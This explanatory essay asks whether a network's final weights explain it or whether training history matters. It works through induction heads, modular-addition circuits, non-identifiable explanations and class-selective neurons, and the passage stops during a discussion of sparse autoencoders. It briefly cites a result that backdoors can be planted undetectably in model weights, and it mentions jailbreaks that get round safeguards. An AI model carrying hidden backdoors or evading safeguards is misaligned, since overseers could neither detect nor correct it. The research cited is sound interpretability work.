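# Do trained weights suffice to explain a neural network, or must its training be studied too?

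## The question, its terms and the argument that weights are enough

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights by correcting them repeatedly. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the network does with any input.

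Researchers who study how neural networks work internally disagree about how much the weights can explain. Most of their work examines a trained network's weights to find out how it produces its outputs. A smaller group holds that nobody can understand a trained network without also studying how training produced those weights. The disagreement involves several separate questions, and the two sides have no conflict on some of them.

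### Networks and where their weights come from

We can write the network as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the full list of weights, which stays the same from one input to the next. The letter f stands for the architecture, the layout of layers and connections that the designers choose before training. In a language model, x is a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and f(x; w) is a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next.

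Training starts from random weights. The network receives a batch of text, and a number called the loss measures how badly it predicted that text. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next: a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, while p = 0.01 costs about 4.6. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then works out which way to move each weight so as to lower the loss, and moves them all a small step:

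w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t); d(t))

The batch at step t is d(t), ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. The training trajectory is the sequence of weights from w(0) to the final setting, w(T), and the finished network is the network with weights w(T). A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Learning dynamics are the rules and regularities by which weights and behaviour change along the trajectory. A random-number generator supplies the initial weights and the order of the data. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, so training with the same code and data but a different seed will end at different weights.

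### An example: the induction head

Suppose a text runs "A B C A B", where the letters stand for any tokens. A reader who notices the repetition will expect C. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, the components that make this prediction in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the prediction takes two of them in different layers. A "previous-token head" records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C holds the information that B preceded it. At the final B, the induction head attends to positions where the recorded token matches the current one, which leads it to C, and it copies C forward by raising its probability.

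Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by those two properties, matching and copying, and test for them on repeated sequences of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, no network can have memorised the sequences from its training text, so a head that passes the test is following a rule that holds for any A and B.

The two heads together form a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose components, and the flow of information between them, jointly contribute to some behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output and measuring how much the behaviour suffers. A component is necessary if the behaviour suffers when it is ablated, and a circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything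 outside it is overwritten.

When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models, the models lost much of their in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text better without any change to the weights. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning there.

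### The argument from determination

The argument that weights are enough has three steps.

1. A network's output depends on its input and its weights, and on nothing else except, where a program samples the output at random, the seed of the sampling.
2. So two networks with the same architecture and identical weights behave identically on every input, however different their histories.
3. So a network's training history adds nothing to an explanation of its behaviour.

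Olah (2022) makes a similar argument in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, comparing the weights to a compiled computer program and the architecture to the machine that runs it. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, so nobody can understand a network by examining its behaviour case by case. The weights avoid this problem because they are "a finite description of a neural network, if we can somehow understand them". Olah does not say that training history is irrelevant, but the comparison suggests that it might be, since a reverse engineer can take a program apart without having seen the programmers' drafts.

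The claim that outputs depend only on input and weights needs a small correction. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial language models can give different answers to the same question even at "temperature 0", a setting under which the software always picks the most probable token. According to the passage Willison quotes from it, the main cause is the varying load on the server, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together. The formula must therefore include the state of the machine when the model runs. It still doesn't need the training history. The earlier part of a conversation doesn't change this, because it is part of the input, x.

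With that repair, the claim about identical networks holds too. Let h be the training history and y the output. Then

P(y | x, w, h) = P(y | x, w)

which says that for anyone who already has the weights, the history carries no further information about the output. Philosophers of science would say that the weights "screen off" the history. Someone could type the numbers in by hand and have the same network.

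The conclusion that weights are enough to explain a network needs a further premise, that the only thing to explain is how behaviour depends on the input, given these weights. Someone who asks why a network contains an induction head, and not just a large table of common word pairs, wants to know why training ended at w and not at some other setting w′. An explanation that takes w as given leaves that question out.

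The same reasoning would also imply that we can do without the weights, which no interpretability researcher would accept. On hardware with reproducible arithmetic, the training code, data and seed together determine w, and therefore every output. If whatever determines the output made everything else superfluous, the weights would be superfluous too. Showing that one thing determines another therefore doesn't establish that the first explains the second to anybody.

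### Four questions about one network

It helps to give the questions names.

- **The output question:** what does the network output on a given input? (After "A B C A B", how probable is C?)
- **The mechanism question:** by what computation does it arrive there? (Does it use a previous-token head and an induction head, or something else?)
- **The origin question:** why did it acquire that mechanism? (What in the data, the architecture or the course of training produced those heads?)
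- **The further-training question:** what would more training do to it? (Would the heads survive a long diet of text in which nothing repeats?)

The argument is right that the weights are enough to answer the output question. They are also enough to answer the mechanism question, because every internal activation and the result of every ablation follow from the input x and the weights w. Two networks with identical weights would give identical results in any experiment on their internal workings.

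Finished weights may hold clues to the origin question, but two training histories could in principle end at the same w, and then no study of w could tell them apart. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that knocking out an induction head in a finished network shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the circuit formed.

One might expect history to matter for further training too. But look at what a training step uses. Many optimisers, the algorithms that carry out the steps, keep running averages of recent slopes along with the weights. Call this stored material the optimiser state, s, and let it include the position in any schedule of step sizes. Then each step has the form

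(w(t+1), s(t+1)) = U(w(t), s(t), d(t))

and nothing from before time t appears on the right except through w(t) and s(t). Given the current weights, the optimiser state and the coming data, the earlier past is screened off here as well. If someone downloads a finished network and trains it further with a fresh optimiser, even the old optimiser state drops out.

Behaviour alone would not be enough for this, as a network with two weights shows. Let f(x; a, b) = a·b·x. The network multiplies its input by 6 both when a = 2 and b = 3 and when a = 1 and b = 6. Suppose each version takes one training step towards the output 7 for the input 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The weights (2, 3) become (2.03, 3.02), and the network then multiplies by about 6.13. The weights (1, 6) become (1.06, 6.01), and it multiplies by about 6.37. Before the step, no test of inputs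 and outputs could have distinguished the two versions, but inspecting their weights would have.

### What weights determine and what anyone can find in them

Even if the weights determine how a network works, a person who has them may not be able to work out how. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this gap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, what it has learned is stored in millions of weights, all of which can be inspected. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt that they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

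Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a network requires a compact description, and that there may not be one. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No such short list of rules is known for Go. Networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, did not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were unintelligible to people. Most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, which is full of specific details. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, understanding has to come from the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, and they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

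This early form of the view that puts training first has a gap too. The training code is easy to understand partly because it is so general. The same hundred lines will produce networks with or without a given circuit, depending on data that nobody can compress either, so nobody can tell from the code whether a particular network has an induction head. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a useful language for describing finished networks may yet be found, and their low opinion of the existing methods dates from 2019, before most of the work on circuits in language models.

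*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's weights can determine a property that no efficient algorithm can detect in them.

Studying training can therefore help in two ways. It can supply a fact that the finished weights do not contain, such as the order in which two circuits formed. It can also point to something in the finished weights that nobody had noticed or had the resources to look for. Barez and colleagues draw a similar line between work that tries to explain the learning trajectory and work that uses it as a tool for analysing behaviour. A discovery made with the tool may be valuable, but it does not refute the claim that the weights are enough to answer the mechanism question.

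### The case against "interpretability creationism"

Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, mockingly calls methods that look only at a network's final state "interpretability creationism". In a 2023 essay of that name in The Gradient, she argues that it is hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story without knowing how a system developed. Researchers find an attention pattern that lines up with grammar, or a neuron that responds to one kind of thing, and conclude that the network needs it. But like a trait in evolutionary biology, the structure may have been useful only at an earlier stage, which seems to be true of some neurons in image classifiers. It may also be a side effect of training, or have mattered only because some later structure depended on it.

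Saphra thinks ablation does not resolve the worry. Experimenters can often make only slight changes to particular units, and these changes put the network into conditions it was not trained for, where it may behave erratically regardless of what the component normally does.

Her own research supplied an example. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different seeds, and the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that the runs had entered separate basins of the loss landscape (the loss pictured as a surface over all possible settings of the weights, with valleys where it is low). But one cluster might have been an earlier stage of the other, in which case the team would have found only that some runs were slower. Checkpoints helped to decide between these explanations. Classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected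 to it as training went on, although some others crossed over to the better cluster. Someone with only the finished weights could have learned part of this by training the classifiers further and watching whether they moved. The team still needed the training trajectories to support its claim that the clusters arose because runs entered different basins.

Saphra does not demand this treatment for every claim. She notes that even ancient people could see that eyes see and hearts pump blood. Analysis of a finished network can likewise establish that certain neurons activate when certain properties are present, or that some kind of information remains accessible inside it. She therefore concedes that studying the finished network can answer the simpler part of the mechanism question. She also grants that observing training does not establish causes without intervention. She proposes only that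 researchers run the same analysis on several checkpoints, which public model families such as Pythia provide, and see whether the interpretation still makes sense.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a later post by Saphra, sorts the evidence more finely. Evidence can come from a finished network or from its development, and in either case it can be an observation, a correlation across many networks or the result of an intervention. Ablating part of a finished network therefore gives causal evidence, but that evidence can still mislead. Removing a head that lost its use earlier in training may do damage because the head has become entangled with the rest of the network. A trait may also look unimportant at the end even though the network relied on it to reach its final solution, much as webbing may help an animal glide before it has wings.

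These worries are not equally strong. When ablating a head does damage, the finished network's computation determines whether that damage reflects the head's real function or its entanglement, so better experiments on the same weights could in principle reveal which. But a stepping stone that the network no longer uses may leave no trace in w.

In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that most interpretability researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. She says the "why" matters for predicting what the model will do in future. That may be true in practice, even though the weights determine the model's response to any new input, and the weights, optimiser state and new data together determine the result of further training. Nobody can try every input, so knowing the origins of a model's behaviour could still make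 prediction easier. Saphra says such work is hard because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and researchers even more rarely have multiple training runs of a large model to compare.

### The 2026 position paper

Biderman, Khan and four colleagues, including Saphra, extend the complaint from interpretability to AI research as a whole in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026). The title borrows a film-makers' phrase for leaving problems to be fixed after shooting. One of the paper's examples is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". Its developer, OpenAI, responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias did not change.

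Biderman and colleagues regard a model as a snapshot of the training process. They accept that asking why a model did X on input Y has some use, for instance in checking a product, but they think a science should ask why the model developed the behaviour. One of their reasons is that an account of the training process would apply to any network that the process produces. Most circuit studies examine a single network, often at a single checkpoint, and typically leave open whether the circuit exists in a larger model or in one trained from another seed.

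The argument from determination cannot establish that a finding generalizes, because one network's weights determine nothing about networks trained from other seeds. Still, testing generality strictly requires only more networks. A researcher could compare a hundred finished networks trained from different seeds, without examining any intermediate checkpoints, and learn a good deal about which mechanisms recur, though not why they do.

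Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the one before: predicting a property of a model before its training run ends, intervening when a run is heading towards an undesirable result, and designing training that reliably produces the desired properties. Scaling laws already predict one such property, a model's final loss, from its size and computing budget. The researchers say these abilities are necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since a fitted curve can predict without explaining anything. All three apply before training ends, when there are no finished weights to analyse.

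Others are less combative. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the internal mechanisms behind a trained network's behaviour, has generally put describing those mechanisms ahead of explaining how and why they form. The paper treats explaining their formation as an opportunity for cooperation. Barez and colleagues distinguish the position paper's programme, which is interested in forecasting and control, from developmental interpretability, whose main aim is to explain the stages of learning.

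Biderman and colleagues answer four opposing views in their position paper. The first is that engineering gets on well enough without theory. They reply that trial and error gives little warning of failures and that success at one scale is a poor guide to the next. The second is that networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory. They reply that scaling laws do yield predictions, and that thermodynamics and genetics deal with random processes. The third is that AI systems can be left to do the research, even if humans don't understand the results. They think this confuses better models with better understanding. The fourth comes from safety researchers who want to reduce harm now by correcting models after training. Biderman and colleagues accept that such corrections are often necessary, but blame the habit of relying on them for recurring failures such as jailbreaks,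 which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

The argument from determination is not among the four. Someone who studies only finished networks could accept all these replies and still hold that w determines how this particular network computes its answers.

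## What has been learned from finished networks alone

The strongest evidence that final weights are enough to find a mechanism comes from a network that only adds two numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the network's algorithm from its final weights and confirmed it by ablation.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

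The task was modular addition, in which numbers run from 0 to P − 1 and then start again at 0, as on a clock face. With P = 7, for example, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2. Nanda and colleagues set P to 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and trained a single-layer transformer on 30% of them. Four attention heads combine information about the two numbers, a and b, and a block of 512 neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the result. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

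A network could deal with the training pairs by storing them in something like a lookup table. The final weights of this one carry out a rule:

1. Place each number on a circle. The first weights turn a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and do the same for b. Here ω = 2πk/P, and the whole number k, the frequency, fixes how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind round the circle.
2. Add the two angles. The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine these values according to the identities
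   cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)
   sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)·cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)·sin(ωb)
3. Compare the total with every possible answer. For each c, the output weights compute
   cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))·cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))·sin(ωc)
   and add up the results for several frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle in the last step is k(a+b−c)/P turns. Because P is prime and k is smaller than P, the number of turns is whole only if P divides a+b−c, which happens only when c is the right answer.

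For 5 + 4 with P = 7 and k = 1, the quantity is cos(2π(9−c)/7). At c = 2 the angle is one full turn, so the cosine is 1. At c = 3 the angle is six sevenths of a turn, so the cosine is 0.62. The table gives the scores of all seven answers for three frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
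| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to the right one. The other frequencies arrange the numbers differently round the circle, so different wrong answers score close to the right one, and when the scores are added up, every wrong answer has a much lower total than the right one.

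### How the weights gave the algorithm away

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that represent the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights leading from the 512 neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting these patterns left less than 0.55% of the size of the weight matrix. The algorithm's formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits over every possible pair of inputs.

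A good fit could still be a coincidence, so they intervened on the network:

- They replaced the activity of 433 neurons with the values that simple trigonometric formulas gave for them. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.
- They removed the five frequencies from the logits one at a time. Each removal raised the loss considerably.
- They removed everything except the five frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%.
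- They removed the ten patterns from the neurons' output. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

The frequencies are therefore both necessary and sufficient. Test loss improved when Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's, so the 5% of variance that the formula missed is not a sign of a second method of adding.

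None of this required a checkpoint. For this network, the final weights answered the mechanism question about as completely as anyone could ask.

### Grokking, read backwards

During training, the same network soon reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while its accuracy on all other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on these unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who watched only the accuracy on unseen pairs would conclude that the network had learned the rule suddenly.

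Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished circuit to study earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. *Restricted loss* is a checkpoint's loss when its logits keep only the five frequencies the finished network uses, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it used to get from memory.

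These measures divided the run into three phases.

- **Memorisation** (up to epoch 1,400). Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its data without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Training loss and test loss hardly moved, which is why the change was invisible from outside.
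- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). Test loss dropped abruptly as the network shed what it had memorised.

The circuit was therefore in place well before the jump in test accuracy. The proposed explanation is weight decay, the part of the training rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Once the circuit can solve the task with smaller weights than the memorised answers need, weight decay favours the circuit and gradually removes the memorised answers. In support of this, the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and they took much longer with less of it.

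Computing restricted or excluded loss requires knowing which five frequencies to keep or remove, and that knowledge came from the finished network. Studying the training trajectory then showed that the circuit grew gradually over some 8,000 epochs, which the final weights don't show. But it didn't correct anything in the account of how the finished network adds. Nanda and colleagues also say that, even with these measures, they cannot tell in advance when grokking will happen.

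The final weights also don't show why this network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 rather than five others. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), researchers could not yet explain the training dynamics of modular addition as well as they could explain the resulting algorithms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an answer for a simpler network without attention, in which the random initial weights determine which frequencies the network learns. This answer to the origin question depends on those initial weights, w(0), which someone who downloads only the finished network does not have.

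### The clock and the pizza

One fully explained network may not be typical. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and concluded that the networks did not all use the same algorithm. They gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. It requires multiplying values that depend on one input number by values that depend on the other, which attention does well. They also trained a version with constant attention, which passes on the same mixture of the two positions whatever the numbers are. This version also solved the task, using a method they called the "Pizza".

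A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. The resulting logit is

|cos(ω(a−b)/2)| · cos(ω(a+b−c))

which is the clock formula with an extra factor in front. The factor depends on the difference between the two inputs, and this gives the method away. In the example with P = 7 and k = 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 make 2. For 5 + 4 the factor is 0.90, but for 6 + 3 it is 0.22, because those two numbers lie nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. A pizza network should be much less sure of 6 + 3 than of 5 + 4, while a clock network should be equally sure of both.

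Zhong and colleagues checked for this in the finished networks. When they kept only one of the circles in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula for about 75%. They also defined "distance irrelevance", a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the logit of the right answer depends mostly on the difference between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. They also trained many networks with attention set at levels from constant to standard, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention increased. The switch came at a higher level of attention in wider networks.

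Both algorithms give perfect accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish them, but researchers could tell them apart from the finished networks' logits and weights. But the method had limits even on this toy problem. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the single-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. They left the algorithms used by the other networks for future study.

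Two later papers dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe them as two ways of carrying out an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. On this account, each frequency acts as a rough remainder that narrows down the answer. In the table for 5 + 4, frequency 1 gives positive scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3; frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6; and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 scores positively on all three. McCracken and colleagues also prove, for an idealised network, that the number of frequencies needed for a safe margin grows only with the logarithm of P.

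In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons sharing a frequency lay on the same disc-shaped surface, which accounted for more than 99% of their variance. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the pizza circuit. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern.

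Even so, the measured differences remain. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, far from the pizza range, for every grokked network it checked on modular addition, under several learning rules. The dispute seems to be partly about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. Two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures, and whether they count as the same algorithm depends on what one wants to know. All sides drew their evidence from finished networks, which is what matters for the argument about weights.

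### From toy networks to language models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one circuit in a single-layer network, and they pointed out that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Researchers studying finished language models have therefore turned to methods that automate part of the search for circuits.

In circuit tracing, researchers train auxiliary networks called transcoders to reproduce what the MLP layers do, using only a few active features at a time from a large dictionary. Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders gives a *replacement model*. For a given prompt, researchers can then draw a graph of the features that influenced one another on the way to the output. The graph describes the original model only as far as the replacement model agrees with it. It also covers only one prompt, whereas the algorithm for modular addition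 covers all 12,769 pairs. Barez and colleagues liken the circuits that Ameisen and others found in language models in 2025 to the simple state machines that much older work extracted from recurrent networks.

In weight decomposition, researchers write the network's own weights as a sum of simpler components, without building a replacement model. They look for a set of components in which only a few are needed for any one input. If the output stays the same when the others are removed, the remaining few are a candidate for the mechanism on that input.

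Either method can be judged by the share of the original network's behaviour that its explanation reproduces, and by the range of inputs on which that share has been measured. An explanation that works on chosen prompts may be correct for those prompts and still leave most of the model unexplained. Barez and colleagues themselves think that methods for explaining internal mechanisms have lagged behind the capabilities of the models.

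### Several explanations for the same weights

A more basic difficulty than coverage is that more than one explanation may pass the field's usual tests. Méloux and colleagues examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term borrowed from statistics, if exactly one algorithm meets the criteria. They trained networks on toy tasks and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

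One common criterion is circuit error, which measures how much a circuit's predictions differ from the whole network's. Another is causal alignment, which requires that changing a variable in the proposed algorithm have the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the same network contained several circuits with zero error, one circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms were causally aligned with one network. The number of valid explanations also grew dramatically with the size of the network.

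Suppose two neurons each switch on when both inputs are on, and the output fires if at least one of the neurons does. The network still gives the right answer every time if either neuron is removed. It therefore contains two perfect circuits of the smallest possible size, and nothing about the outputs favours one over the other.

The problem seems to extend beyond toy models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found structurally different circuits that perform identical functions in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took language models from three families, picked the group of neurons that a typical study would report as responsible for an answer, and tested every subset. Alternative subsets that performed the same function were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

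Better experiments can reduce the number of candidates. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured whether its competing circuits did the same thing, and found that they were not interchangeable. Where such candidates disagree about the network, at most one can be right, so further ablations can rule out the others.

But experimental results can depend on the method used. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* compared two kinds of ablation on the same neurons. One sets a neuron's output to zero, and the other replaces it with the neuron's output on some other input. The two methods gave completely different results for which neurons mattered. They test different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but a researcher who reports only one may mislead readers. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for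 Causal Claims* that validating an explanation is not the same as singling it out from the alternatives. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions under which its tests would single out one explanation.

Simplicity doesn't always single out one explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many incompatible circuits remain even after a researcher selects for accuracy and small size. It gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so no rule that respects the symmetry can choose between them. The same is true of the pair of identical neurons.

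### Whether training history could break the ties

Suppose that checkpoints of the two-neuron network showed one neuron forming at step 1,000 and the other at step 5,000. That order might help to explain why the network has two. But both neurons do the same work in the finished network, and removing either one alone changes nothing, so forming first would not make the older neuron *the* mechanism. The network has two copies, either of which is enough, and removing them separately and then together would show this without the checkpoints.

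The same holds for any two explanations that every possible experiment on the finished network supports equally well. They agree about how the network computes, so its training history cannot be used to choose between them. Non-identifiability is therefore a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found the circuit for a behaviour, but it gives no special reason to study training in order to learn how the network computes.

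In practice, a network's training history may be more useful than this suggests. A group of 20 neurons has over a million subsets, so testing every subset soon becomes impossible for larger groups. Researchers could use a record of which components appeared together to decide where to look first, and a circuit that persists across checkpoints may be a better candidate than one that comes and goes. Some of this record might be recoverable from the weights themselves. Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, trained models on the weights of many networks and could infer, among other things, how far a network's training had progressed.

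The weights of Zhong and colleagues' pizza network contained three main circles, which contributed most to its predictions, and three extra ones. Each extra circle was suited to exactly the pairs that one of the main circles handled badly, those on opposite sides of the main circle. Yet the extra circles contributed little to the predictions, and on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the extra circles had formed early in training to make up for the weakness of the main ones, then lost their importance as weight decay pruned the network. The finished weights show that the extra circles exist and how little they do now, but finding out whether the network once depended on them requires earlier checkpoints.

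## What earlier checkpoints show that the last one does not

Testing the conjecture about the pizza network's extra circles would require earlier checkpoints. By comparing checkpoints of image classifiers and language models, researchers have sometimes found that a popular interpretation of the finished network was wrong. A better test on the last checkpoint might have exposed some of these mistakes too. In other comparisons, researchers recorded things that had disappeared by the end of training.

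### Neurons that respond to one class

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture and weakly to the rest. These neurons looked like natural units of explanation, because a researcher can name what each one responds to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured a neuron's selectivity with an index:

SI = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

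Here μmax is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average activity for all the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to all classes has an index of 0, and one that responds to only one class has an index of 1. If the average activity is 3 for the top class and 1 for the rest, the index is 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos asked whether networks need selective neurons, and they thought that ablating single neurons in a finished network could not answer this. Redundant neurons, like the pair in the two-neuron example, can make an essential property look unimportant. Ablation also cannot show whether the network would have performed well if it had never had the neuron.

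They therefore altered training by subtracting α times the average selectivity index from the loss, so that a negative α penalises selectivity. With less selectivity, a ResNet18 classifier gained more than 2% in test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10's small images lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and lost about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Biderman and colleagues describe this as a discovery that selective neurons damage performance. That fits the ResNet18 result, but in the ResNet20 most of the selectivity was unnecessary rather than harmful.

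Researchers still did not know why networks form these neurons at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the answer in how selectivity changes during training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs and computed the index after every epoch. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four modules (successive blocks of layers). It fell over the next three to five epochs in the first three modules and then levelled off, but it stayed high in the last module, which supplies the final classification.

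Ranadive and colleagues then ablated the most selective neurons at successive checkpoints. In the first and third modules, this did more damage early in training than later, though the trend was less clear in the second. They concluded that the selective neurons in the first three modules of a finished network are vestigial, left over from an earlier stage and no longer needed. They also found that early and late modules represented pictures in very similar ways during the first epochs. This suggested to them that the network was then close to linear, and that later layers were using the selective neurons of earlier ones as crude shortcuts to the answer.

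The evidence for this account has two weak points. Ablating randomly chosen neurons in the first three modules did more damage than ablating selective ones at every epoch, including the earliest. So although selective neurons were more important early in training than later, they were never the most important ones. The selectivity curves also show averages for whole modules, which can rise, fall and level off even if different neurons are selective at epoch 1 and at epoch 90. The curves therefore do not establish that the neurons selective at the end had been selective since the beginning.

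To test whether the early peak mattered, Ranadive and colleagues repeated training with a strong penalty on selectivity in the first three modules. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was lower throughout training. When it began after the first epoch or later, accuracy was almost as high as usual. Networks also recovered if the penalty ended after a few epochs, but they needed more than 20 further epochs to do so. Something about early selectivity evidently helps training, but the researchers do not know what.

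Studying the last checkpoint alone would have been enough to prevent the original misreading. On finished networks, Ranadive and colleagues found that ablating the most selective neurons in the first three modules did less damage than ablating random ones, and other researchers had reported similar results in 2018. Ablating neurons in groups can address the worry about redundancy, and this too can be done on the finished network. According to Leavitt and Morcos, one earlier study did this and found signs that selectivity helps after all. The earlier checkpoints helped answer the question of where selectivity came from, by showing when it arose and that the network once depended on it more.

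### Plausible features in untrained networks

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now look for meaning in combinations of neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each feature has a fixed direction, d, which is a pattern of activity across the layer. Its strength, z, varies by token and is zero on most of them. Researchers infer what a feature stands for from the tokens on which it is active.

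A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to describe and score them. The model first writes a short description of a feature from examples of text that activate it. It then receives the description and new examples with some tokens marked, and judges which of the marked tokens activate the feature. If its judgments are accurate, researchers count the feature as interpretable.

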